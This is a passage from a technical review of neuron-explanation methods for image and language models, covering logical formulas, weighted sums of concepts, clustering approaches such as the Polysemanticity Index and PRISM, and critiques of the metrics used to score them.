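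Adding concepts to the list helps if someone thinks of the right ones. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replace the human labels with a segmentation model, which outlines whatever concepts the user names. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, but the dataset had no such label, and the search returned "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. When the researchers added the missing concepts and searched again, the new formula included them and scored higher. Some properties, such as visual patterns, remain difficult because current segmentation models do not outline them well.

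The formula also depends on the source of the labels. La Rosa and Gilpin compared formulas based on human labels with formulas based on a segmentation model's labels for the same images. For the units' strongest activations, the two sets of formulas shared only 56 percent of their labels. Some disagreements are harmless, such as "CD player" versus "video player". Others arose because neither method had a label for the pattern that the images shared.

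Unsuitable images can cause worse errors. La Rosa and Gilpin tested a bird-species classifier on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, and one unit received the label "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328. That score is higher than those of the house, dog and train detectors above, yet the classifier's own dataset contains no pool tables. The unit may fire on pool tables, but this doesn't explain what it contributes to recognizing birds.

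### What the threshold removes

All these methods first reduce the activation to "fires" or "does not fire", which discards its strength. The table shows this for the four neurons that combine "striped" and "dog". It repeats their activations and gives the formula that exactly matches each neuron at each of two thresholds, one low and one high.

| Neuron | Neither | Striped only | Dog only | Striped dog | Fires above 0.5 | Fires above 1.5 |
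|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | striped OR dog | striped AND dog |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | striped AND dog | striped AND dog |
| OR | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | striped OR dog | striped OR dog |
| XOR | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | no exact match | no exact match |

The sum neuron has the same formula as the OR neuron at the low threshold and as the AND neuron at the high threshold. A neuron that adds two effects can therefore appear to require both concepts only because the threshold is high.

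The search can't match the XOR neuron exactly because it adds one concept at a time. If the last step is "OR dog", the formula is true for every dog, including striped ones. If it is "AND dog", the formula is false for everything that isn't a dog, and if it is "AND NOT dog", it is false for every dog. XOR fits none of these patterns, so no formula built this way can express it, however long. The closest formula is "striped OR dog". Its IoU is 2/3 if the four combinations cover equal areas, and close to 1 if striped dogs are rare. On ordinary photographs, the XOR neuron and the OR neuron might therefore receive the same formula with nearly the same score.

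La Rosa and colleagues recover some of the lost information by using a clustering algorithm to divide a unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. They then find a separate three-concept formula for each range. This would distinguish the sum neuron from the AND neuron, which has no intermediate activations. However, the sum neuron's middle range contains the pictures with exactly one of the two concepts, and the search cannot express this XOR pattern.

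In ResNet-18, many units responded to general things such as buildings or sky in their lower activation ranges and to more specific objects in the higher ones. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Unit 368 responded to unrelated concepts in different ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. A formula for the strongest activations alone would miss some of these concepts, even though masking any one of the five ranges changed between 10 and 14 percent of the network's predictions.

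The average IoU was highest in the weakest activation range (0.27) and lowest in the strongest (0.09), but this doesn't mean that the formulas for weak activations are better. Most of them were lists of colors, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the search found the same kind of formula in untrained networks. Larger regions have a higher IoU by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover half of every image have an IoU of one third, while two that each cover 0.5 percent have an IoU of about 0.0025. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much area the formula and the activation range cover.

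### Why 31 percent and 85 percent are not comparable

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 random units by hand and classified about 85 percent as polysemantic. This is higher than Mu and Andreas's 31 percent at least partly because La Rosa and colleagues used a stricter test. Mu and Andreas asked whether the concepts in a single formula describing the strongest activations were related. La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as having a single meaning only if the labels for all five activation ranges were related.

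A stricter test could account for the whole difference. If each of a unit's five ranges independently had a 31 percent chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84 percent of units (1 − 0.69⁵) would have at least one such range. This is only an illustration, because a real unit's ranges are not independent and concepts can also be unrelated across ranges. The two studies also used different formula lengths, and La Rosa and colleagues caution that their judgments are subjective. Neither study gives a good estimate of how many neurons are polysemantic in general.

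### Whether the search finds the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards concepts that score poorly alone, even if they would score well in combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU up to a given length. For each partial formula, it calculates an upper limit on the IoU its extensions could reach and a lower limit on the IoU they are sure to reach. It discards a partial formula when its upper limit is below another's lower limit, so it never discards the best formula. On Broden, this took about 1.6 hours per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search.

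With this algorithm, La Rosa and Gilpin checked three-concept formulas on Broden, where labels often overlap, so a single pixel can be labeled "cat", "leg" and "black". Beam search missed the optimal formula for 9 percent of the units in ResNet-18, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in DenseNet. These misses include formulas that had the same IoU as the optimal one but connected the concepts differently. Without such ties, the figure for DenseNet is about 28 percent.

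Most of the optimal formulas that beam search missed used different concepts from the formulas it found, often joined by AND or AND NOT. For unit 30 of ResNet-18, beam search found "balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette" (IoU 0.088), while the optimal formula was "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior" (IoU 0.100). Beam search tends to miss the conjunctions that an analyst would need to recognize nonlinear mixed selectivity.

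However, the average IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077 among the ResNet-18 units for which the two searches disagreed. Differences this small can still change the interpretation. For unit 39, beam search found "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", which suggests a detector of bedding, with an IoU of 0.044. The optimal formula was "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", which suggests a polysemantic neuron, with an IoU of 0.047. The optimal formula has the higher IoU by definition, but a lead of 0.003 is weak evidence that it describes the neuron better.

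Some formulas cannot be told apart on the available images. For one unit, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal algorithm found "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, and the dataset has no such picture, so deciding between them would require a new one. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second formula because the first suggests that dining rooms suppress the response to ball pits, which nobody has observed. But nobody has observed the neuron firing for a ball pit in a dining room either, as the second formula implies it would.

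### Why longer formulas score higher

A search for formulas of up to ten concepts includes all the shorter ones, so raising the maximum length cannot lower the best IoU. In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) found that three-concept formulas had a higher IoU than single labels for at least 99.8 percent of the units in each of four networks. They argue that IoU favors longer formulas, not more precise ones.

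It takes very little for an extra concept to raise the IoU. Suppose a formula has intersection *I* and union *U*, and that adding a concept with OR brings in a new area. The neuron fires on *i* pixels of this area and does not fire on the other *e*. The new IoU is (*I* + *i*)/(*U* + *e*), which is higher than before if

*i*/*e* > *I*/*U*.

At an IoU of 0.05, adding a concept raises the IoU as long as the neuron fires on more than one new pixel for every 20 on which it is silent. This rate is well above chance, since the neuron fires on only 0.5 percent of positions overall. But a formula can still contain concepts on which the neuron is usually silent.

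Makinwa and colleagues propose a different measure, detection accuracy. It is the share of images containing what the formula describes in which the unit fires on at least part of that content. By this measure, the single label scored higher than the three-concept formula for about half of the units in three of the networks and for 38 percent in AlexNet. In ResNet-18, average detection accuracy also tended to fall as formulas grew longer.

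Detection accuracy can identify concepts that don't belong in a formula, but it can't show that one is missing. For the neuron that fires on 24 equal concepts, each single label and the complete disjunction all have perfect detection accuracy. When Makinwa and colleagues used the measure to choose formulas, 438 of the 512 units in ResNet-18 got a single label.

Formulas add little activation coverage, which measures how much of a unit's activation a label accounts for. In La Rosa and colleagues' comparison, three-concept formulas covered on average 15 percent of the area where a unit fired most strongly, against 14 percent for single labels. Mu and Andreas acknowledge "considerable unexplained behavior" even with formulas of length ten, and suggest that noise or concepts missing from the Broden dataset could be responsible.

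### Overlap and causation

Correlated concepts, such as beards and neckties, can make a formula match where a neuron fires without describing what makes it fire. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* also raises the question of whether a network uses a unit at all for the concept that Network Dissection assigns to it. Removing the unit and observing the output can help answer that, but it would not show which concepts make the unit fire.

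La Rosa and colleagues come closer to testing what drives a unit. They hide everything in an image except the area the formula describes and compare the unit's activations before and after, using a similarity score that is 1 if the pattern does not change. The score averaged 0.62 for single labels and 0.57 for three-concept formulas, with wide variation between units. Longer formulas were therefore no better at isolating the parts of the image that determine the unit's activations. The test also treats the formula as a whole, so it cannot show whether each concept matters or whether "AND" is the right connection.

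Mu and Andreas changed individual concepts in images, but they measured the effect on the network's prediction rather than on the unit's activation. The unit that matches non-blue water contributes to the class "swimming hole". When they turned the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, ResNet-18 and several other networks changed their prediction to "grotto". In another example, pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed ResNet-18's prediction to "clean room", as the formula of a contributing unit had suggested, but the other networks did not make this mistake. These are selected examples, and a change in color could affect the prediction through many units. Recording the water unit's activation for the same water in blue and in another color would directly test the "NOT blue" part of its formula.

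## Describing a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, and scoring the description

A weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" predicts how strongly a neuron fires, whereas a logical formula predicts only whether it fires. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Oikarinen and Weng, describes neurons with such sums and fits them to the full range of activations, not just the strongest.

### How much the strongest activations matter

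Oikarinen and Weng began by testing whether the images that activate a neuron most account for most of its effect on the network. They set the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero one at a time. For each of 50,000 images, they recorded the change in accuracy and in loss (a measure of how little probability the network gives to the right answer). A channel's impact on an image is the average of these two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total. For each channel, they then ranked the images by how strongly each one activates it and added up the sizes of the impacts, starting from the top.

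| Images, most activating first | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block | Share of impact, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 100 images has more than seven times the average impact, but there are so few of them that together they account for only 1.5 percent of the total. An explanation based on those images could be correct and still miss most of what the channel does.

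However, the measurement may overstate the role of weak activations. Setting a channel to zero removes both its variation and its average activation. The average carries no information about the image, and the next layer could make up for losing it by adding a constant. Replacing each activation with the channel's average would have removed only the part that depends on the image.

### Building the sum

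The method starts from a table of the probability that each concept is present in each image. One version takes these probabilities from the image collection's class labels and from broader categories such as "mammal". The other estimates them for 8,438 class names, Broden labels and common nouns using SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

A regression then predicts the channel's average activation in each image from the concept probabilities, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. This still leaves too many concepts for a readable description, so a greedy search builds a shorter one. At each step, the search tries the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and adds the one that improves the prediction most. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the correlation with the real activations by at least 0.02 on a separate set of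 images. A final regression without the penalty sets the weights.

For neuron 136 in ResNet-50's last block, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The neuron fires most strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. The earlier methods that Oikarinen and Weng compared found only the snow because they rely on the strongest activations. A formula such as "snow OR dog" would include both concepts but treat them alike, while a sum can give dogs a smaller weight.

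### How well the sums predict activations

Oikarinen and Weng score descriptions by simulation, a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced for language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A second model predicts the neuron's activations on new inputs from the description alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For images, a different SigLIP model estimates the probability that each concept in the description is present, and the weights turn these probabilities into a predicted activation. The 10,000 test images were not used to build the description.

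*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison, shows how much of the improvement comes from using several concepts. The table gives average scores for ResNet-50's last block. CLIP-Dissect uses an image-text model to choose a single label, and INVERT builds logical formulas from class labels.

| Description | Concepts per neuron | Correlation |
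|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 1 | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.19 |
| Weighted sum cut to one concept (SigLIP) | 1 | 0.24 |
| Mu and Andreas's formulas | several | 0.14 |
| INVERT formulas | several | 0.23 |
| Weighted sum (class labels) | 4.4 on average | 0.29 |
| Weighted sum (SigLIP) | 4.7 on average | 0.38 |

Fitting the whole activation range raises the score from 0.19 to 0.24 even with a single concept, and adding more concepts raises it to 0.38. Additional concepts matter less in ViT-B/16, an image classifier with a different design, where the score rises from 0.30 with one concept to 0.35 with the full sum. The full sum there uses fewer than two concepts per neuron on average.

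The comparison with Mu and Andreas's formulas is somewhat unfair because the Broden labels lack many of the animal species that ResNet-50 learned to recognize. INVERT (0.23) and the class-label version of the weighted sum (0.29) use the same kind of labels, so their scores are better evidence that sums predict activations more accurately than formulas do. However, INVERT selects its formulas to do well on a different measure.

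The SigLIP version may also score higher because its judge is a related model. When Oikarinen and Weng used a judge from another model family, the SigLIP version's score in ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while the class-label version's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. Both still scored higher than the single-label methods.

All these scores are low in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.38 means the description explains about 14 percent of the variance in a neuron's activation. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng ran the network with the predicted activations in place of the real ones. A score of 1 means the network's loss did not change, and 0 means the prediction did no better than substituting the neuron's average activation. The SigLIP sums scored 0.07 and the best single-label method scored 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short description.

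Averaging over positions also discards where in the image a channel fires. Oikarinen and Weng think this is partly why scores were lower in earlier layers, between 0.22 and 0.27. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by simulating an activation for each patch of the image.

The weighted-sum method also scored highest in a test with human judges. Oikarinen and colleagues paid people to mark which images contained a given concept, then correlated their answers with the activations of 200 neurons. The average correlation was 0.19 for concepts chosen by the weighted-sum method and 0.16 for those chosen by CLIP-Dissect. But the study used only single-concept descriptions because judging several concepts per neuron costs more, so it doesn't show whether people would find the full sums accurate.

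### What a weighted sum can express

A weighted sum can describe a neuron with linear mixed selectivity exactly if the list includes the right concepts and the probabilities are accurate. Like any linear regression, it misses interactions, and how much this matters depends on how often the concepts occur together.

If "striped" and "dog" are each fully present in 5 percent of images, independently of each other, the best-fitting sum for each of the four neurons that combine them gives both concepts the same weight. The table shows this weight for each neuron, along with the share of the neuron's variance that the sum explains.

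| Neuron | Weight on each concept | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 100% |
| AND | 0.1 | 10% |
| OR | 1.9 | 97% |
| XOR | 1.8 | 90% |

The OR and XOR neurons look almost additive because striped dogs are rare, so a high score doesn't show that a neuron adds its concepts. The AND neuron gets tiny weights, and its weighted sum reaches a correlation of only 0.31. That is close to the average scores for ResNet-50, so neurons that require combinations of concepts could be one reason those scores are low. Missing concepts and errors in the estimated probabilities could be others.

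The variables *a* and *b* are 1 when "striped" and "dog", respectively, are present, and 0 otherwise. If the weighted sum also includes the product *ab*, the AND neuron is 2*ab*, the OR neuron is 2*a* + 2*b* − 2*ab*, and the XOR neuron is 2*a* + 2*b* − 4*ab*. The weight on *ab* is the interaction between the two concepts.

With 8,438 concepts, however, there are about 36 million such products. An analyst could try only products of concepts that the search has already selected, which gives at most 45 pairs for ten concepts. This would probably miss the AND neuron, because its separate concepts have such small weights that the search may select neither. Since SigLIP accepts phrases, the analyst could also add likely combinations such as "striped dog" to the concept list.

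The version based on class labels cannot find interactions between classes. ImageNet, the collection used to train and test ResNet-50, gives each image only one class label, so the product of two different class labels is always zero. For example, a photograph of a dog on a sled has a single label, such as dog or sled.

Suppression is easier to express with a weighted sum, because a concept that lowers the activation can have a negative weight. However, the greedy search in the published pseudocode ranks candidates by signed weight, so it tries concepts with large positive weights first and will rarely reach the negative ones. Descriptions like "water AND NOT blue" may therefore be uncommon among these sums, even if many neurons behave that way.

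### What a small weight means

For one neuron in ResNet-50, the class-label version gives 2.12 × lemur + 1.19 × beverage + 0.36 × mammal + 0.44. Lemurs are mammals, so the predicted activation is 2.92 for a lemur, 0.80 for another mammal, 1.63 for a beverage and 0.44 for anything else.

The weight on "mammal" is small, but it applies to many more images. A concept's contribution to the variance is roughly *w*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *w* is its weight and *p* is the share of images that contain it. If 20 percent of the images showed mammals and 0.2 percent showed lemurs, "mammal" would contribute more than twice as much as "lemur", even though a ranking by weight alone would put "lemur" higher.

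It is less clear that the neuron responds to mammals in general. The SigLIP version's description keeps "lemur" and "mammal" but adds the Newfoundland dog, the spitz and the angora, and replaces "beverage" with "cup". A weak response to all mammals can produce similar predictions to a stronger response to a few furry ones. Comparing the neuron's activations on short-haired and long-haired mammals would help distinguish the two.

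Correlated concepts can mislead here too, as neckties did for the beard neuron. Neuron 136 might respond only to snow, and its weak response to dog-like animals might arise because some of them appear in snowy photographs. Class labels would record a husky in the snow only as a husky, so the regression would attribute the snow's effect to the dog. Adding "snow" to the list, as the SigLIP version can, reduces the problem. But if SigLIP fails to detect snow in some images, the presence of a husky still helps predict the neuron's response and keeps part of the weight.

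Scoring the description on new images from the same collection does not reveal this error, because huskies appear in snow there too. When OpenAI announced Bills and colleagues' work, it acknowledged the same weakness in their method, saying that even high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar text because they describe a correlation. Photographs of the same kinds of dog with and without snow would help show whether neuron 136 responds to dogs.

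### How a score can reward an incomplete description

The choice of score affects whether a description must cover all of a neuron's concepts. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that almost all published scores compare the same two lists: the neuron's activation on each input and the presence of the concept in each input. They examined 18 metrics for this comparison.

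Their simplest example is a neuron that fires only for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of the activating pictures that show the concept, is perfect for the overly broad label "animal". Precision, the share of the pictures showing the concept that activate the neuron, is perfect for "dog", although the neuron also fires for the cat. IoU, the overlap measure used in Network Dissection, is perfect only for "pet".

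Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned these two errors into general tests. The missing-label test deletes a random half of a correct concept's labels, and the extra-label test adds as many false labels as there are true ones. A good metric should give a lower score after either change. To pass, a metric had to do this for more than 90 percent of neurons, both on average across eight groups of units in vision and language models and in calculations with ideal neurons.

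The missing-label test represents a label that names only one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts. If a neuron responds equally to two equally common concepts, a label for one of them leaves out half of the inputs that activate the neuron. With more concepts, it leaves out a larger share. The next table applies the definitions of eight metrics to an invented neuron that responds to five separate concepts, each present in 0.1 percent of images. Its activation is 1 when any of the five is present and 0 otherwise. The overly broad label covers all the images that activate the neuron and an equal number that do not. The complete, correct label scores 1 on all eight metrics.

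| Metric | One of the five concepts | Overly broad label | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.20 | 1 | no |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | no |
| Accuracy | 0.996 | 0.995 | no |
| Mean activation difference | 0.996 | 0.50 | no |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.75 | no |
| IoU | 0.20 | 0.50 | yes |
| F1 score | 0.33 | 0.67 | yes |
| Correlation | 0.45 | 0.71 | yes |

Accuracy is the share of images on which the label and the neuron agree. The mean activation difference is the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on the rest. AUC here is the chance that an image with the concept activates the neuron more than an image without it, with ties counting as half. A label that covers a fifth of the neuron's activity gets a nearly perfect score on all three, because the images it misses are a tiny part of all the images without the concept. F1 combines precision and recall.

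Cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall over a range of thresholds, also passed. But cosine similarity could hardly identify the correct concepts after Oikarinen, Yan and Weng added a constant to every activation. They recommend correlation instead, which an added constant does not change. Correlation also did best in a separate test on units with known concepts. IoU and F1 passed on average, but in one of the eight groups their scores fell for only 57 percent of neurons when half the labels were missing.

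Some recent methods for polysemantic neurons use metrics that failed. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each neuron in a language model five descriptions and scores them on generated text by AUC and mean activation difference. In GPT-2 XL, the average AUC was 0.65 for all five descriptions and 0.85 for the best one. Neither average measures how much of a neuron's activity the five descriptions together account for, and the higher one can come from a single concept per neuron.

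Metrics that are insensitive to missing labels are useful with generated text because the ordinary text used for comparison may contain the concept without a label, and these metrics don't penalize the description for this. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng therefore suggest using generated examples to measure precision and existing data to measure recall.

The choice of inputs can also make a good metric fail. Bills and colleagues computed correlations on a few text excerpts, half of them chosen because they activated the neuron most. With this sampling, correlation failed the extra-label test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only for "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The error goes unnoticed unless one of five random excerpts contains "2001".

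Huang and colleagues checked 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 under this method. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so about half of the text that activated a typical neuron did not fit its description. This could happen because the neuron also responds to concepts the description omits, or because the description words a single concept badly. The researchers also found no evidence that the neurons causally represented the described concepts when the model predicted text.

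Even correlation over all inputs can give a high score to a description that leaves out a weaker concept. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for snow and 0.3 for dogs, and the two concepts are equally rare and unrelated. The label "snow" has a correlation of 0.96 with the activation, higher than the 0.88 for "snow or dog", which treats both responses as equally strong. The weighted sum, snow + 0.3 × dog, has a correlation of 1. If dogs were ten times as common as snow, the correlation for "snow" alone would fall to about 0.73.

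The greedy search has the same problem, because it adds a concept only if the correlation rises by at least 0.02. In this example, it would leave out dogs if the neuron's response to them were less than about a fifth as strong as its response to snow.

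## Finding a neuron's concepts by clustering the inputs that activate it

Clustering methods don't need an analyst to list concepts in advance, as formulas and weighted sums do. Clustering methods collect inputs that activate the neuron strongly, convert each one to a vector called an embedding, group inputs with similar embeddings, and then name each group. If a neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, clustering should produce a group for each, even if nobody thought to test the neuron for cars.

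Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used an early version of this method on image classifiers. For the output neuron "grocery store", they took the roughly 1,300 training images of that class and used the activations of a late layer as embeddings. They reduced these to two dimensions and applied k-means, which divides points into *k* clusters by assigning each point to the nearest cluster center. With *k* set to 10, the results included rows of produce and the front of a store. Finding clusters isn't enough to show that a neuron is polysemantic, because these are different views of one concept and k-means would have returned ten clusters for any other neuron too.

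### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar offer their Polysemanticity Index as a way to find neurons whose strongest activations split into distinct groups that people can name. For each channel, they find the 50 image patches that activate it most. Each patch covers the channel's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it at one position. They embed the patches with CLIP and use k-means to divide them into two, three, four or five clusters. Three scores then describe the result:

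- *S* measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch, let *a* be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The patch's silhouette is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), which is close to 1 if the clusters are tight and far apart. *S* is the average silhouette, and the number of clusters is the one that makes it highest.
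- *Q* measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).
- *D* measures how clearly CLIP can name the clusters. It compares each cluster's average embedding with text prompts built from 200 class names and 67 general concepts, and takes the gap between the best match and the second best. *D* is the average gap.

Chance alone can make all three scores positive. For each score, Gupta and Kumar therefore compute 20 values from randomized data, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and calibrate the real value as follows:

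*Ŝ* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = (*S* − μ)/σ.

A calibrated score of 0.5 means the real value is no higher than chance would produce. The index is the product *Ŝ* × *Q̂* × *D̂*, so a neuron at chance level on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125. The product is meant to be high only for neurons that do well on every score, but it can also rank a neuron with two strong scores below one at chance on all three. For example, a neuron with calibrated scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.1 gets 0.098.

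Despite its name, "distinctness", *D* also doesn't measure how distinct the clusters are from one another, because its formula never compares them. If a neuron's patches form one cluster of dogs seen from the front and another of dogs seen from the side, "dog" could be the clear best match for both, and *D* would be high even though the neuron has only one concept.

### Results on ResNet-50

Gupta and Kumar applied the index to layer3 and layer4, the last two blocks of ResNet-50, using small photographs from 200 classes. They tested whether the scores separate real neurons from randomized data. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a real neuron scores higher than a randomized one, so 0.5 means no separation.

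| Score | layer4 | layer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| Clustering (*Ŝ*) alone | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Class labels (*Q̂*) alone | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| Names (*D̂*) alone | 0.874 | 0.820 |

The text of the same paper reports an AUROC of 0.599 for the full index on layer4 and calls it "impressive". Its introduction reports about 0.99, so 0.599 is probably an error, but the two figures would support very different conclusions.

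The index was also higher in layer4 than in layer3, with the median layer4 channel scoring above three quarters of the layer3 channels. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth, but the method itself could produce this difference. They describe the top-scoring channels in layer3 as responding to textures and simple patterns, such as fur and latticework, and those in layer4 as responding to things like dog faces and car wheels. Class labels describe objects better than textures, so *Q* and *D* would probably give layer4 a higher index even if neurons in both blocks had the same number of concepts.

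### Why the calibration fails

The perfect AUROC for clustering does not follow from the method as described. To randomize the data for *S*, Gupta and Kumar apply one random rotation to all 50 embeddings of a neuron. A rotation preserves every distance between points, so it does not destroy the cluster structure, as they argue it does. The silhouette depends only on these distances and should therefore be the same for the rotated data as for the real data. Then *z* is 0 and *Ŝ* is 0.5 for every neuron, so the AUROC should be about 0.5.

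Either the code did something different, or the result comes from randomness in the clustering. K-means starts from random centers, so two runs on identical distances can produce slightly different clusters. The standard deviation σ would then be tiny, and dividing by it could turn a trivial difference into a large *z*.

The clustering score needs a working baseline because k-means divides any data into clusters. For example, cutting a line of evenly spread points in the middle gives an average silhouette of about 0.63, even though no gap separates the halves. With the rotation as the baseline, the index reduces to half of *Q̂* × *D̂*, so the clustering score has no effect on how neurons rank. A better baseline would cluster random points drawn from a single cloud with the same center and spread as the real embeddings.

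The rankings are also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used fewer than the original 50 patches, the rank correlation with the original ranking was about 0.21 for 10 patches, 0.41 for 30 and 0.42 for 40. The top 40 patches are all among the top 50, so removing just a fifth of the data reordered the neurons substantially. Changing CLIP's text encoder had a larger effect on *D*, whose values for 200 neurons had a rank correlation of only 0.21 between the two encoders. Gupta and Kumar call the rankings robust to reasonable changes in the settings, although they concede in a caption that the rankings remain sensitive to the number of patches. They suggest using the index to choose neurons for closer study, but an analyst who changed either setting could select quite different neurons.

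No revised version or published reply seems to have addressed these problems. Gupta and Kumar have since proposed another index in *DPMI*. It uses a statistical mixture model to infer the number of clusters, then weights that number by how different the clusters are. On an artificial benchmark, its rank correlation with the true degree of polysemanticity was 0.755, higher than for seven other measures. For a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, where Fourier analysis provides an independent answer, the correlation was only 0.255, which is statistically significant but too weak for judging individual neurons.

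### The patch-swap experiment

To test whether the clusters matter causally, Gupta and Kumar chose 10 neurons in layer4 with a high index. For each one, they replaced the patch that activated the neuron most in an image and measured the change in activation. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. They compared this with four controls:

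- A patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered the activation.
- A patch from an unrelated neuron also lowered it.
- A patch from the same cluster, inserted elsewhere in the image, left the activation at the original position almost unchanged.
- A change to a different region of the image did not raise the activation either.

The difference between the same-cluster patch and each control was statistically significant. The drop for unrelated patches is good evidence that the content of the patch matters. But the drop for patches from the other cluster is puzzling, because those patches are also among the 50 that activate the neuron most. If the neuron responds to either of two concepts, replacing one with the other should keep the activation high.

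Gupta and Kumar interpret this drop as showing that the neuron responds specifically to one cluster's features, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it represents both. Perhaps one cluster activates the neurons more strongly than the other, or the inserted patches did not fill the receptive field and did not match their surroundings. In the second case, the neuron's response to a patch would depend on what surrounds it, and a list of clusters does not describe such interactions.

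They also take the third control as evidence that the neuron is sensitive to a feature's location. But a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so the channel may well have responded to the moved patch at its new position, where they did not measure it. The experiment also included no neurons with a low index. A neuron that responds only to dog faces might react the same way to swaps between front and side views, so the results don't show that the index identifies polysemantic neurons.

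### Testing cluster names on generated images

A name can fit a cluster's images without describing what activates the neuron. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore test each name on new images. They cluster a neuron's 20 most activating image patches, use CLIP to choose two names for each cluster from a word list, and use an image generator to make pictures of each one. They then measure how often these pictures strongly activate the neuron. For neuron 162 in ResNet-18, the names included "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of curly coats strongly activated the neuron 98 percent of the time, but pictures of beards did so only 26 percent of the time.

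In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the method's names had an average activation rate of 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the other methods. Part of this lead may come from the method removing names that fail the test. The rate also doesn't show whether a method missed a concept, because it covers only pictures of concepts the method named.

Instead of clustering inputs, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose concepts. An image generator makes five pictures of each concept, and the neuron's average activation on them is the concept's score. The language model then uses these scores to propose better concepts. For one neuron, this replaced the label "pool table" with "weightlifting". The analyst doesn't have to think of concepts, but the method still scores them one at a time. For 100 neurons in ResNet-50,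 its best labels had an average AUC of 0.97 on generated pictures, but their correlation with activations on real images was only about 0.08.

### PRISM: five descriptions for each neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* applies clustering to language models. PRISM, the method it introduces, works in three steps:

1. It runs a large collection of web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and averages the neuron's activation over each excerpt. From the top 1 percent of excerpts, it samples 1,000 at evenly spaced ranks. This gives more variety than taking only the strongest.
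2. A separate language model embeds the excerpts, and k-means divides them into five clusters.
3. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, receives the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster, with the most activating tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they share.

PRISM also scores polysemanticity by the average similarity of the five descriptions. The less similar they are, the more polysemantic it considers the neuron.

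To evaluate a description, the researchers generate ten texts that fit it and compare the neuron's activations on them with those on 1,000 random texts. The table gives the average AUC for 60 neurons in each of two models. The last two rows come from a check in which the researchers paired neurons in GPT-2 XL with descriptions written for other neurons.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
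|---|---|---|
| From the five strongest excerpts | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Bills and colleagues' method | 0.64 | – |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 |
| Transluce's method | – | 0.59 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Random, average of five | 0.52 | – |
| Random, best of five | 0.65 | – |

The figure of 0.53 for GPT-2 XL is probably a copying error, because the smaller GPT-2 Small has the same figure and the same confidence interval. The share of neurons that the generated texts activated more than the random ones did is also the same for both models, at 11.86 percent. That equals 7 out of 59, but the researchers tested 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL and 59 in GPT-2 Small.

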